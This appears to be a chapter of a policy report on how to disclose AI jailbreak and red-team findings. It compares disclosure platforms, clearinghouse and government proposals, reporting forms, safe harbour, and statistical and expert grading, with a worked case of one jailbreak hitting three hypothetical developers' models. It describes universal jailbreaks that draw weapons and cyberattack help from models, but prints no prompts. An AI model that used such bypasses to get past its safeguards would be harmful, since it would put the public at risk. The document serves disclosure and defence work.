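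A platform can sell early access and still limit the delay before publication. The Zero Day Initiative also protects its owner's customers before the public learns of a flaw, but its *Disclosure Policy* sets a 120-day deadline and allows extensions only in rare circumstances.

0DIN also publishes some working attacks. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a free scanner that runs ready-made attacks, called probes, against an AI system and counts how many succeed. It came with 179 probes from the wider community and six from the bounty programme. These let a company test its own chatbot against attacks that worked on real products. The paid edition adds nearly 500 probes for flaws that 0DIN has not yet disclosed, so customers get working attacks before the public knows of them. The safety of this arrangement depends largely on how carefully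 0DIN chooses its customers and how well they guard the probes.

### Public databases

Several organisations keep lists of AI failures. The AI Incident Database gathers harms already reported in public. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) takes cases that users submit and sorts them by whether they concern security, ethics or performance. MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics attackers use against machine learning systems, and collects incident reports alongside it.

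None of these platforms both warns developers and informs the public. In their survey of reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that AVID and the AI Incident Database publish reports but don't coordinate with other organisations. A tester who submitted an unfixed jailbreak to AVID could therefore expose it before any developer had heard of it. MITRE shares the reports it collects through ATLAS with other organisations, but doesn't publish them.

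Eight systems in the survey accept reports about any company's AI, but only three of them both coordinate and publish: CERT/CC, 0DIN and an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD's monitor tracks harms and hazards across all kinds of AI, so CERT/CC and 0DIN are the closest existing services to a platform for red-team findings.

FLARE-AI's reports are compatible with AVID, so a platform could send the public part of each finding there once an embargo ends. If an attacker later used a reported jailbreak to hurt someone, the AI Incident Database could record the harm and link it to the earlier finding. These linked records would start to give researchers the kind of data that CVE numbers provide for software.

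### Open prompts and secret tests

Academic researchers often need the prompts themselves. JailbreakBench, a research project that began in 2024, publishes them in an open repository, along with a fixed set of harmful requests and a ranking of attacks and defences. Researchers can test a new defence against the same prompts as everyone else. Without a shared set, each team tends to pick its own attacks, and two papers that both report a 90% success rate may have measured different things.

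Open prompts are also available to attackers. The danger depends mostly on whether the method still works on a current, capable model, so a repository's maintainers have to consider more than the model in the original experiment. They can't take a prompt back once other people have copied it.

Publishing prompts can also make a benchmark less reliable as a measurement, because developers can train their models to refuse those prompts. A model may then score well while close variants of the same attacks still work. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing and AI benchmarks, avoids this in its jailbreak benchmark by keeping the prompts secret, as Gray Swan does, and publishing only scores.

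Keeping the attacks secret makes a score harder to cheat, but outsiders then can't tell whether the attacks were strong or whether the graders counted harmless answers as dangerous. A developer that receives only a score can't repair much either, because it doesn't know which attacks succeeded. A score also describes a model only on the day of the test, so it doesn't record whether anyone warned the developer of a particular flaw or how long the repair took.

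### Proposals for a clearinghouse

The disclosure coordination centre that Longpre and Appel propose would do more than FLARE-AI, which several of the same researchers later built. It would send each report to everyone who could help with the flaw. Besides the model's developer, this might include the suppliers of its training data, the sites that host the model, the makers of apps that use it and government agencies. Sending reports this widely is useful because products often contain another company's model without the public knowing, so a researcher can't easily work out who needs a warning.

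For sensitive flaws, the centre would also set the delay before publication and handle developers' requests for more time. This gives an independent body control of the date, but developers could still delay publication as long as they liked if it granted every request. Longpre and Appel don't say what would justify an extension. They want developers to run bounties for flaws, but don't name a funder for the centre.

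Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse focuses more directly on jailbreaks. It would verify the identity of anyone who submits findings, which makes sense for a body that handles weapons-related material but might deter researchers who prefer to stay anonymous. It would grade each finding on a scale built with input from all the leading developers, and ask outside specialists to judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. Then it would warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time.

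Developers could also pool examples of jailbreaks on the clearinghouse's secure servers and use them to train classifiers that block attacks. Pooling would help a developer that has seen only a few examples of an attack, but it would also make the servers a very attractive target.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for a limited embargo that allows a reasonable time to fix the flaw, but they don't specify how long. When the embargo ended, the researcher could describe the work publicly and would receive a bounty funded by the participating developers. Confidentiality agreements could still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but not a high-level account of the finding. The clearinghouse would publish statistics on how often each model's safeguards failed, how severe the failures were and how long the repairs took.

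Barton-Cooper and Gleave name the Frontier Model Forum, Guidelight and SecureBio among the organisations with overlapping proposals. The Forum has also arranged for its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. In principle this is the quickest way to warn a competitor, because no outside body has to receive and check the report first. But there is little evidence of such sharing, so members may rarely do it, or they may do it often without saying so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the extent of the sharing made public, which would show which is true without revealing any jailbreaks.

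SAFE, the draft incident exchange, has a similar limit because its reports would stay confidential. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia, Cisco and three other companies led the drafting. The alliance behind SAFE would look for failures that recur across its members, and companies could learn a good deal from this.

### Government as the coordinator

Two proposals would put the US government in charge. The more recent one came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, after the shutdown of Fable 5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic then cut off all public access. Anthropic called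 the problem a potential narrow jailbreak and said the evidence was only verbal, while the administration said the evidence came from a highly credible partner. Weeks later, the model was still offline and the two sides had not publicly settled how serious the flaw was.

CNAS wants a standing process to resolve such disputes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, would run it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying. They would receive new jailbreaks, reproduce each one along with variants, and test whether it works on other companies' models. They would then rate its severity, share the result across government, and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the security risk. The government could respond with anything from requiring a simple repair to cutting off public access.

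This would probably have helped with Fable 5, since someone would have reproduced the jailbreak before the government acted on it. Government experts could also judge some weapons-related answers better than a private body, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

However, the process would give two agencies control over what the public learns. Part of the NSA's job is breaking into foreign computer systems, so it could have a reason to keep some jailbreaks secret, particularly those that affect foreign models. This concern resembles the objection to China's disclosure rules, although CNAS does not propose to stop researchers from publishing on their own. A developer might also hesitate to report a flaw to officials who can take its product offline.

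The older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), describes an early warning system for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or escaping human control. A finder, who might work for the developer, a government or neither, would report evidence of such a capability to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, to give them as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

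One of their hypothetical cases shows how this differs from a jailbreak platform. During training, a company discovers that its new model is very good at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and CISA confirms the result. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. Nobody needed to bypass a safeguard, and fixing the company's model would not have solved the problem, because someone else was going to build a similar one.

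Anthropic did something similar with Project Glasswing, but it chose the firms itself. A public coordinator might have given more weight to hospitals or small utilities that lack the connections to be chosen.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why people might avoid a government coordinator. Companies worry that officials will leak their trade secrets. An outside tester who gets a model to produce classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties for receiving it. If definitions are vague, companies that fear punishment for staying silent may report everything and bury the important cases. CNAS's process has the same problems, and legal protection for people who report in good faith would ease only some of them.

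### The designs side by side

| Design | What it stores | What the public sees | Who can hold back publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Nothing by default | Nothing directly | The reporter and each recipient | No bounties |
| CERT/CC | Case files | Vulnerability notes | CERT/CC | No bounties |
| 0DIN | Full findings | Short descriptions of about one finding in ten, and a few working tests | 0DIN, for flaws in models | 0DIN pays researchers and sells access |
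| AVID and the AI Incident Database | Case records | The records | The databases' editors | No bounties |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incident reports | A catalogue of tactics, without the reports | MITRE | No bounties |
| JailbreakBench | Prompts and results | Prompts and results | The project's maintainers | No bounties |
| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark | Secret prompts and results | Scores | MLCommons | No bounties |
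| Longpre and Appel's centre | Flaw reports | Reports, after a delay | The centre, which can extend the delay | Developers fund bounties; no funder named for the centre |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Full findings and shared training data | High-level accounts and statistics for each model | The clearinghouse, until the embargo ends | Developers fund bounties |
| CNAS's process | Jailbreaks and test results | Whatever the agencies authorise | Two US agencies | US government |
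| O’Brien and colleagues' system | Evidence of dangerous capabilities | Information after defenders have had time to act | No single body, since other ways of sharing stay open | US government, if it hosts the coordinator |

### Choosing a design by its aim

Of the arrangements that already partly exist, FLARE-AI feeding into CERT/CC is the best for fast repair. Every affected developer can learn of a flaw at about the same time, and experienced staff can follow up with those that don't answer, which may be why software patches came faster when CERT/CC was involved. But CERT/CC's expertise is in software, so it would probably need outside help to judge whether a model's chemistry advice was dangerous. It also has no bounty to attract researchers who could sell their findings elsewhere.

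0DIN pays bounties, but the developer has to wait for validation and a contract before it learns about a jailbreak. A platform that copied 0DIN's bounties should warn developers of the most dangerous jailbreaks before it settles the payment. Its staff would sometimes pass on a false alarm and waste some of an engineer's time, but that does much less harm than leaving a universal jailbreak open for two weeks.

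For public accountability, readers need to know which developer received a warning, how serious the flaw was and when the developer fixed it, but they don't need the prompts. Of the designs here, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's comes closest to providing this information. A score-only benchmark is a useful addition because it gives every model the same test, while a clearinghouse covers only the flaws that people happen to report. CNAS's process is weaker for public accountability because the government would know much more than the public.

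In each of these, the public gives up the ability to check the verdict. Appeals to independent adjudicators, as Cattell and colleagues proposed, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Researchers who study attacks and defences need the actual prompts, which accountability doesn't require. A count of severe jailbreaks won't help them build a better classifier. Open repositories serve them best and are reasonable for weak models or for attacks that no longer work anywhere important. For current jailbreaks, a platform could let approved researchers run experiments on its own servers, such as testing a defence against the stored prompts, without taking copies away. This would be slower than downloading a file, and researchers without a well-known employer might struggle to get approval. O'Brien and colleagues point out that giving more outsiders access makes it more likely that someone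 finds a flaw, but also increases the number of people who could reveal it.

One organisation could serve all three aims if it gave each audience a different part of the finding. Developers would get the full report immediately, approved researchers could use the prompts under supervision, and the public would get the grade and the dates. The rule for publishing findings would matter more than how they are stored. Under 0DIN's rule for models, the public learns little until the danger has passed, so developers face no public deadline. A better rule would set a fixed date for revealing that the flaw exists and whether the developer has repaired it, but keep the method secret for as long as it is dangerous. Attackers might take the announcement as a hint about where to look, which is a real drawback, but they would still have to find the jailbreak themselves.

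Even that rule would achieve little for open-weight models, for which O'Brien and colleagues' list of defenders is more useful than any deadline. If a freely available model gives real help with making a pathogen, warning DNA synthesis companies may still prevent an attack, since they can screen suspicious orders. Most designs for jailbreak disclosure start by identifying who can fix the model, but a platform that handles open-weight models must also identify who can make the model's answers less dangerous.

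## Taking in reports from researchers

A platform for red-team findings depends on researchers to submit them. Before it opens, its operators have to decide which reports to accept, how much to ask of researchers, and how to protect them from repercussions. Existing channels often fail at intake, before anyone has judged whether a finding is serious.

### Reports that led nowhere

Barton-Cooper followed xAI's instructions when he reported his universal jailbreak. The company's bug bounty rules put problems with the model out of scope and sent researchers to its safety email address, where he got only an automated reply. *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2*, from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends setting up a dedicated email address or web form so that a report reaches someone who can help fix the problem. xAI had a dedicated address, but Barton-Cooper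 couldn't tell whether anyone had read his report.

Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. It doesn't think a disclosure programme suits jailbreaks, because it believes fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found two options. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. Or the user can fill in a legal form explaining why the answer is unlawful in their country, though Google warns that this doesn't guarantee any action. Neither option has a place to describe the method, so Google could block one bad answer without learning about the jailbreak that produced it.

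Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides may be right. Making a model robust in general probably does take years, but that is no reason to refuse a report about a method that works today.

A platform can avoid the simplest of these failures with little effort by issuing a case number at once, promising a reply from a person within a set number of days, and letting the reporter check the case's status. Many companies don't even promise a reply. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Among vendors with a channel, 65% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws committed to a response time, compared with 31% of those that didn't.

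### Which reports to accept

The 27% acceptance rate given earlier covers only the 11 vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaks; three of those vendors accepted them. Google's policy says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may not be feasible. Other vendors reject various AI flaws because they can't reproduce them or see no security impact.

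These reasons make some sense for a security team whose job is to protect the company's customers, but much less for a platform meant to protect third parties.

FLARE-AI takes the opposite approach and accepts every kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident. Reporters don't have to work out which category theirs belongs to, and fewer real problems get lost at the start. This suits a service that forwards reports, but it would suit a jailbreak platform less well because staff would have to rerun each attack and pay specialists to judge the answers. It seems better for a jailbreak platform to accept a report only if the tester got a named model to give help that its developer means to block, in one of a published list of dangerous fields. Staff could forward everything else to FLARE-AI or a suitable database themselves, since a researcher who gets a bare rejection may not try again.

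The rule also has to cover open-weight models. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* advised disclosure programmes to account for retrained copies in their guidance. Getting harmful answers from a copy that someone has retrained not to refuse reveals nothing about the original's safeguards. The platform should accept jailbreaks that work on the version the developer released and reject those that work only on altered copies.

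### What the form should ask

Longpre and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of reporting forms so far. Besides surveying the 12 systems, they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers and four from bodies that coordinate disclosure. Most of the organisations were North American or European.

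The study identified five recurring problems:

1. Researchers can't find the channels or tell how they work. Many didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, and fewer had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. They were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 systems allow.
2. The systems accept different things and classify them differently. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but its reward programme covers only three.
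3. The forms collect inconsistent information. OpenAI's form on the bounty site Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS has 53. Most ask only for the model's name, although developers also need the version, the reporter's location and how the reporter reached the model, such as through the company's website or another firm's product.
4. Recipients seldom pass reports on. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or soon will, which recipients need to know to decide what is urgent.
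5. Few systems give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

The survey compared the forms' contents but did not measure how well the forms work. OpenAI's seven fields might work well if someone there followed up with questions, and MITRE's 53 might put off most people who open the form.

FLARE-AI's own form is meant as a compromise. It starts with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, covering basics such as the system, the kind of flaw and a description. Reporters can fill in up to 30, including steps to reproduce the flaw and statistical evidence.

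The consultation changed some details of the form. The "policy violations" field became "potential policy violations", because the old label made it sound as if the reporter was confessing to them. The form also gained separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society, since a flaw that does little harm to any one person can do a lot of damage across millions of users.

Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports, quicker sorting or better coordination, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future work. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, which revealed confusing terms and missing options, but these sessions didn't compare the form with any other. An operating platform could make that comparison fairly easily by randomly giving visitors a short or long form, then counting how many finish it and how many of the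 reports staff can reproduce.

For jailbreaks, I would also require the number of attempts and the number of successes. A screenshot can look the same whether the jailbreak worked once in two attempts or once in two thousand.

### Lessons from DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at DEF CON in 2024 in which a panel spent two days handling reports about OLMo. Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. The organisers had deliberately written unachievable claims into the model's documentation, and participants had to show that OLMo fell short of them. The panel judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation.

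Reviewing one report properly was like a small academic peer review, so the panel checked reports in stages and gave a full review only to those that passed the checks that took less work. It sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown a single example of a known type of failure rather than evidence that the model failed systematically.

Participants found the high standard discouraging, so the panel began to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. Because people could mass-produce jailbreak prompts, the panel had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day. One security engineer was annoyed first by the high standard and then by the end of the small payments, but he later documented systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without both the early money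 and the later push. This is their interpretation of a single case, though it fits the rest of their account.

The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't report only the attempts that succeeded. Spot checks found several reports whose data didn't support their claims. A platform that receives reports from elsewhere won't have such records unless it asks for them, and a dishonest reporter can edit a log before sending it. The platform could offer researchers a workspace for testing models and log every attempt. This would need the developers' cooperation, and some researchers wouldn't want anyone watching them work.

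While reading reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had set up OLMo's safety filter wrongly. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, instead of refusing outright, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants couldn't see this setting, and outside testers of commercial models usually can't see such settings either. Their reports should therefore record the exact product and time of the test, so that the developer can look up the settings.

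The panel had legal and technical experts available but still had to work out questions such as whether a particular chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues think it coped partly because the participants had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports. The panel could also talk to them in person. Reviews will probably take longer on a platform that takes reports by web form from chemists, hackers and speakers of many languages.

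### What to prepare before inviting reports

In *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC considered how far cyber security methods could help with AI safeguards, drawing partly on the institute's experience of judging one of Gray Swan's red-teaming competitions. Their main condition, as Rowe reports in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, is that a developer should already be good at managing security and disclosure before it invites reports, because otherwise it may mishandle them.

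According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies also recommend a clearly defined scope and an internal review, so that the developer deals with the weaknesses it can find itself before paying outsiders to look for more. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique ID numbers and tools for copying and sharing a test. They warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

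This advice was written for developers, but most of it applies to an independent platform. A platform can't repair models, so its internal review would be a rehearsal in which staff submit old, already repaired jailbreaks through the form and check whether the reports reach the right people and the files stay secure. The DEF CON organisers had three months to prepare, combined four separate pieces of software, and ended up running something close to a help desk. That was manageable for two days in one room, but a year-round service would need more preparation.

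### Protecting the person who reports

Testing for jailbreaks means asking a model for things its usage policy forbids, so a developer may be unable to tell a careful tester from an attacker until the tester gets in touch. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who expose flaws. A ban can end a project for someone who studies these models for a living, or several projects if it extends to their other accounts.

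US law is a further worry for researchers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical protections. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges under the first act for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A tester who talks a chatbot into giving weapons advice hasn't broken into a computer, which may make prosecution unlikely but also makes it hard to say whether the work counts as security research.

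A safe harbour tries to remove both worries. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) sets out wording for two promises, one legal and one technical. In the legal promise, the company agrees not to sue anyone for good-faith research within its rules. It treats their testing as authorised, waives the terms of use that would forbid it, and makes their good faith known if someone else sues them. In the technical promise, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, lets suspended researchers appeal, and restores accounts it penalised wrongly. Testers probably need the technical promise more often, since suspending an account takes far less effort than bringing a lawsuit.

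Much then depends on what counts as good faith. IBM (2025) defines it as accessing a computer solely to test or investigate a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make such systems safer. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask first if they aren't sure.

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. Such policies often leave jailbreaks out of scope, and they can also contain rules that are poorly suited to jailbreak testing. For example, Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove a flaw. One harmful answer is enough to prove that a jailbreak works, but researchers need many to show that it is universal.

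HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Those that do must treat good-faith AI research as authorised, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if others sue them over that research. The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher whose jailbreak works on three companies' models needs a promise from each company.

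A platform can't waive another company's terms, but it can ask every developer to sign the same promise not to enforce them against good-faith researchers, and publish a list of those that have signed. It shouldn't withhold warnings from developers that refuse, because their users would bear the risk, but it could withhold extras such as access to pooled jailbreak data. The platform's dated record of a report could also help a researcher who later has to prove good faith.

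Anonymous reporting gives researchers only limited protection. A developer needs the prompts to repair a jailbreak, and it can search its logs for those prompts to find the account that sent them. FLARE-AI's form has an optional field for session identifiers, which speed up the developer's work but also make the reporter easier to identify. A researcher who wants to stay hidden therefore needs the promise about accounts as well as an anonymous form.

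I would also put the identity check later than Barton-Cooper and Gleave do. Submitting a report doesn't give the sender any dangerous material, so checking who they are then does little to protect the public. Checks make more sense before the platform pays someone or shows them part of a withheld file.

### Material the platform must not receive

Child sexual abuse material needs different treatment from other harmful content. Some offences involving it are strict-liability, meaning a person can be guilty without bad intent, and Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. This can apply to AI-generated images as well as photographs. A researcher who attached such an image to a report could be committing an offence, and a platform that forwarded it to developers could be distributing it. A company's safe harbour wouldn't help, because its promise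 doesn't bind prosecutors.

The platform has to ask whether a report involves child sexual abuse material before it accepts any file. If a reporter using FLARE-AI answers yes, the form stops the ordinary submission and shows where to report the material instead. The child safety groups that Longpre and colleagues consulted named the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK as places to report it. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave such guidance.

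A single question can miss cases because people describe the same problem in different ways. The experts wanted the warning to appear under several categories of harm, and developers wanted a second check just before submission. Some experts proposed a parallel report with no images, prompts or free text, recording only that a named model has this weakness. This seems worthwhile because the developer may otherwise not learn of the flaw until the authorities contact it. Staff should never rerun such a test, and the platform's rules should prohibit researchers from trying one, even to find out how far a universal jailbreak reaches.

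### Floods of weak reports

Two days of mostly manual work produced more single-prompt jailbreaks than the DEF CON panel wanted. AI tools now let one person produce attacks and polished reports far faster. Suppose a first check takes 15 minutes, a full review takes 10 hours, and one report in five deserves a full review. Staff would then spend 450 hours on 200 reports, compared with 2,000 hours if they fully reviewed them all. But another 2,000 worthless reports would add 500 hours of work, even if staff rejected every one at the first check.

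Some of the first layer can be automatic. Software can reject a report with no model version or no count of attempts, and it can try the method a few times on the named model, which would also expose many invented transcripts. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system like Bugcrowd's, which gives people with a good record access to more programmes, but a newcomer with a serious finding has no record. A platform could order the queue by reputation and still move up any report that passes the automatic test.

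Banning AI-written reports would be a mistake, because a researcher who uses a model to write clearer English or run thousands of tests can still have a real finding. Piao and colleagues found two vendors whose policies address researchers' use of AI, one of which requires researchers to disclose it. Disclosure seems harmless but will do little against people who are trying to deceive the platform.

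Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that near-duplicate reports, which differ only slightly in their prompts, could swamp a system, and suggested software that compares meaning instead of exact wording. The platform should group these reports rather than delete them. If five unconnected people report the same jailbreak in a month, an attacker could probably find it too, and the count would help fill in the missing data on how often jailbreaks are rediscovered.

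### An example: one jailbreak, three developers

Suppose an outside researcher finds a universal jailbreak that works on models from three imaginary companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder and Birch run their models on their own servers. Cedar's model is open-weight, and the researcher tested it on her own computer. She wrote 30 harmful requests, ten each about chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tried each one ten times on every model. The platform's intake entry reads as follows.

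| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Received | Day 0, through the web form; case number issued at once |
| Reporter | Independent researcher; the platform knows her name, and she asks it not to tell the developers |
| Has the flaw already caused harm? | Not that she knows of |
| Could someone with bad intent use it? | Yes |
| Sexual material involving children? | No, and she did not test for it |
| Systems | Alder's and Birch's current models, through their paid services; Cedar's model as released, with no retraining |
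| Alder result | 126 successes in 300 attempts (42%); 26 of 30 requests worked at least once |
| Birch result | 27 successes in 300 attempts (9%); 14 of 30 requests worked at least once |
| Cedar result | 231 successes in 300 attempts (77%); all 30 requests worked at least once |
| What she counted as success | The model gave a detailed answer instead of refusing; no specialist has checked the answers |
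| Evidence | The method and all 900 transcripts, sent by encrypted upload after the first questions |
| Earlier reports | She emailed Alder nine days before and got an automated reply |
| Publication | Nothing published; she wants to publish a general account later, without the prompts |
| Safe harbour | Alder's covers jailbreaks; Birch's excludes them; she used no account to test Cedar's model |

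Birch is the company most likely to ban her. Staff can leave her name and account details out of its copy, but Birch could still find her by searching its logs for the prompts. Staff should ask Birch for a written promise not to penalise her account. Before they send anything, they should also tell her that the warning will go out even if Birch refuses.

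## Checking a finding and grading its severity

The researcher who reported on Alder, Birch and Cedar counted every detailed answer as a success, and no specialist had read the answers. The platform's staff must therefore rerun the jailbreak and check whether the answers would help an attacker before they grade the finding's severity. Developers and governments don't yet agree on how to grade severity. In June 2026 a disagreement over one jailbreak kept Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

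### Measuring how often a jailbreak works

A language model's output is partly random, so a jailbreak can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers can therefore only estimate its success rate. If it works in 18 of 20 attempts, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 70% to 97%.

Small tests also say little about whether a repair worked. Suppose the same jailbreak now fails 20 times in a row. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ straight failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

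$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an attack fails 20 times out of 20 after a repair, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 14%, and at that rate an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within five attempts. After 300 failures the limit is about 1%. For $n$ failures with no successes it is close to $3/n$, so it takes about 3,000 attempts to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If the attack worked 70% of the time before the repair, 20 failures are enough to show that the repair helped, because even a fall to 14% is large, but not that it would stop someone who keeps trying.

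The tester's own count will often be too high, even if the tester is honest, because testers try many variants of a jailbreak and report the best one. If someone tries 50 variants 20 times each, and each variant works half the time on average, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will succeed 15 or more times. Staff should run new attempts and leave the tester's out of the published rate. They should also send the same requests without the jailbreak, because if the model still answers, the jailbreak isn't the cause.

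These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at one request usually aren't. Alder's model answered 42% of the time, but four of the 30 requests failed all ten times. If every attempt had a 42% chance of working, a given request would fail ten times in a row only 0.4% of the time. The model evidently refuses some requests much more reliably than others.

If $m$ attempts at the same request have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ attempts in total carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With ten attempts per request and a correlation of 0.3, the researcher's 300 attempts on each model are equivalent to about 81 independent ones. The interval around Birch's 9% then widens from roughly 6–13% to 4–17%. Staff would learn more by writing new requests than by repeating the old ones.

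Repeating a test, however often, can't rule out jailbreaks that nobody has tried. CNAS recounts that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The formula would put the success rate below 0.002%, but it doesn't apply here because attackers invent new methods instead of drawing from a fixed set. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger jailbreak in February 2026.

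### Judging whether the answers would help an attacker

Researchers have often counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model didn't refuse. *SceneJailEval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues) describes the mainstream methods for judging jailbreaks as yes/no tests, some of which search the answer for set phrases or run it through a toxicity classifier. A long, confident but useless answer can pass such a test.

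Souly and colleagues showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that common evaluation methods overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgements. They also found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to answer a chemistry question may also make it worse at chemistry. Their own evaluation method scores how useful the answer is, so a response that complies but gives little useful information scores low.

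Later scoring systems are meant to measure usefulness directly. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, based partly on how accurate and detailed the model's answers are, as 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* explains. An answer needs at least 70% on a standard test to qualify for a bounty, but 0DIN suggests a lower threshold, such as 20%, for judging a safeguard. The lower threshold makes sense because a developer should worry about partly helpful answers even if they don't qualify for a bounty.

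Part of this scoring is automatic. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a test about a biological weapon in which software looks for signs that the answer covers certain stages of the work and gives numerical values, then weights what it finds. A checklist is fast and treats every submission alike, but an answer could mention every expected stage and still get the important details wrong. A high score is therefore better evidence that a specialist should review the answer than that the answer is dangerous.

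Whether staff need a specialist to check that an answer works depends on whether they can test it safely. If a model writes code to exploit a software flaw, staff can run it on an isolated computer to see whether it works. Nobody should make a nerve agent or grow a pathogen to check a model's instructions, so a chemist or biologist has to judge them by reading. Even when code works, staff need an expert for the harder task of comparing it with what an attacker could have done without the model.

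Experts' time is expensive, so they can read a random sample of the answers instead of all of them. They should not know which model wrote each answer, and the sample should include some deliberately useless answers to check that the experts notice them. In the running example, staff rerun the jailbreak with 30 new requests, ten attempts each, and specialists read 24 of the successful answers from each model.

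| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers in 300 new attempts | 120 (40%) | 24 (8%) | 237 (79%) |
| Sampled answers that would help an attacker | 18 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Estimated useful answers per 100 attempts | 30 | 1 | 20 |

Cedar's model answers about twice as often as Alder's, but its answers are less often useful. The samples are small, but the intervals for the share of useful answers don't overlap (about 12% to 45% for Cedar's model and about 55% to 88% for Alder's), so the difference in quality is probably real. Birch's model occasionally gives a useful answer, but an attacker would have to recognise it among seven useless ones.

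### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the issue with US officials.

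On 12 June, the government banned foreign users from both models. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Its relations with the government were already poor because the Pentagon had recently named it a supply-chain risk.

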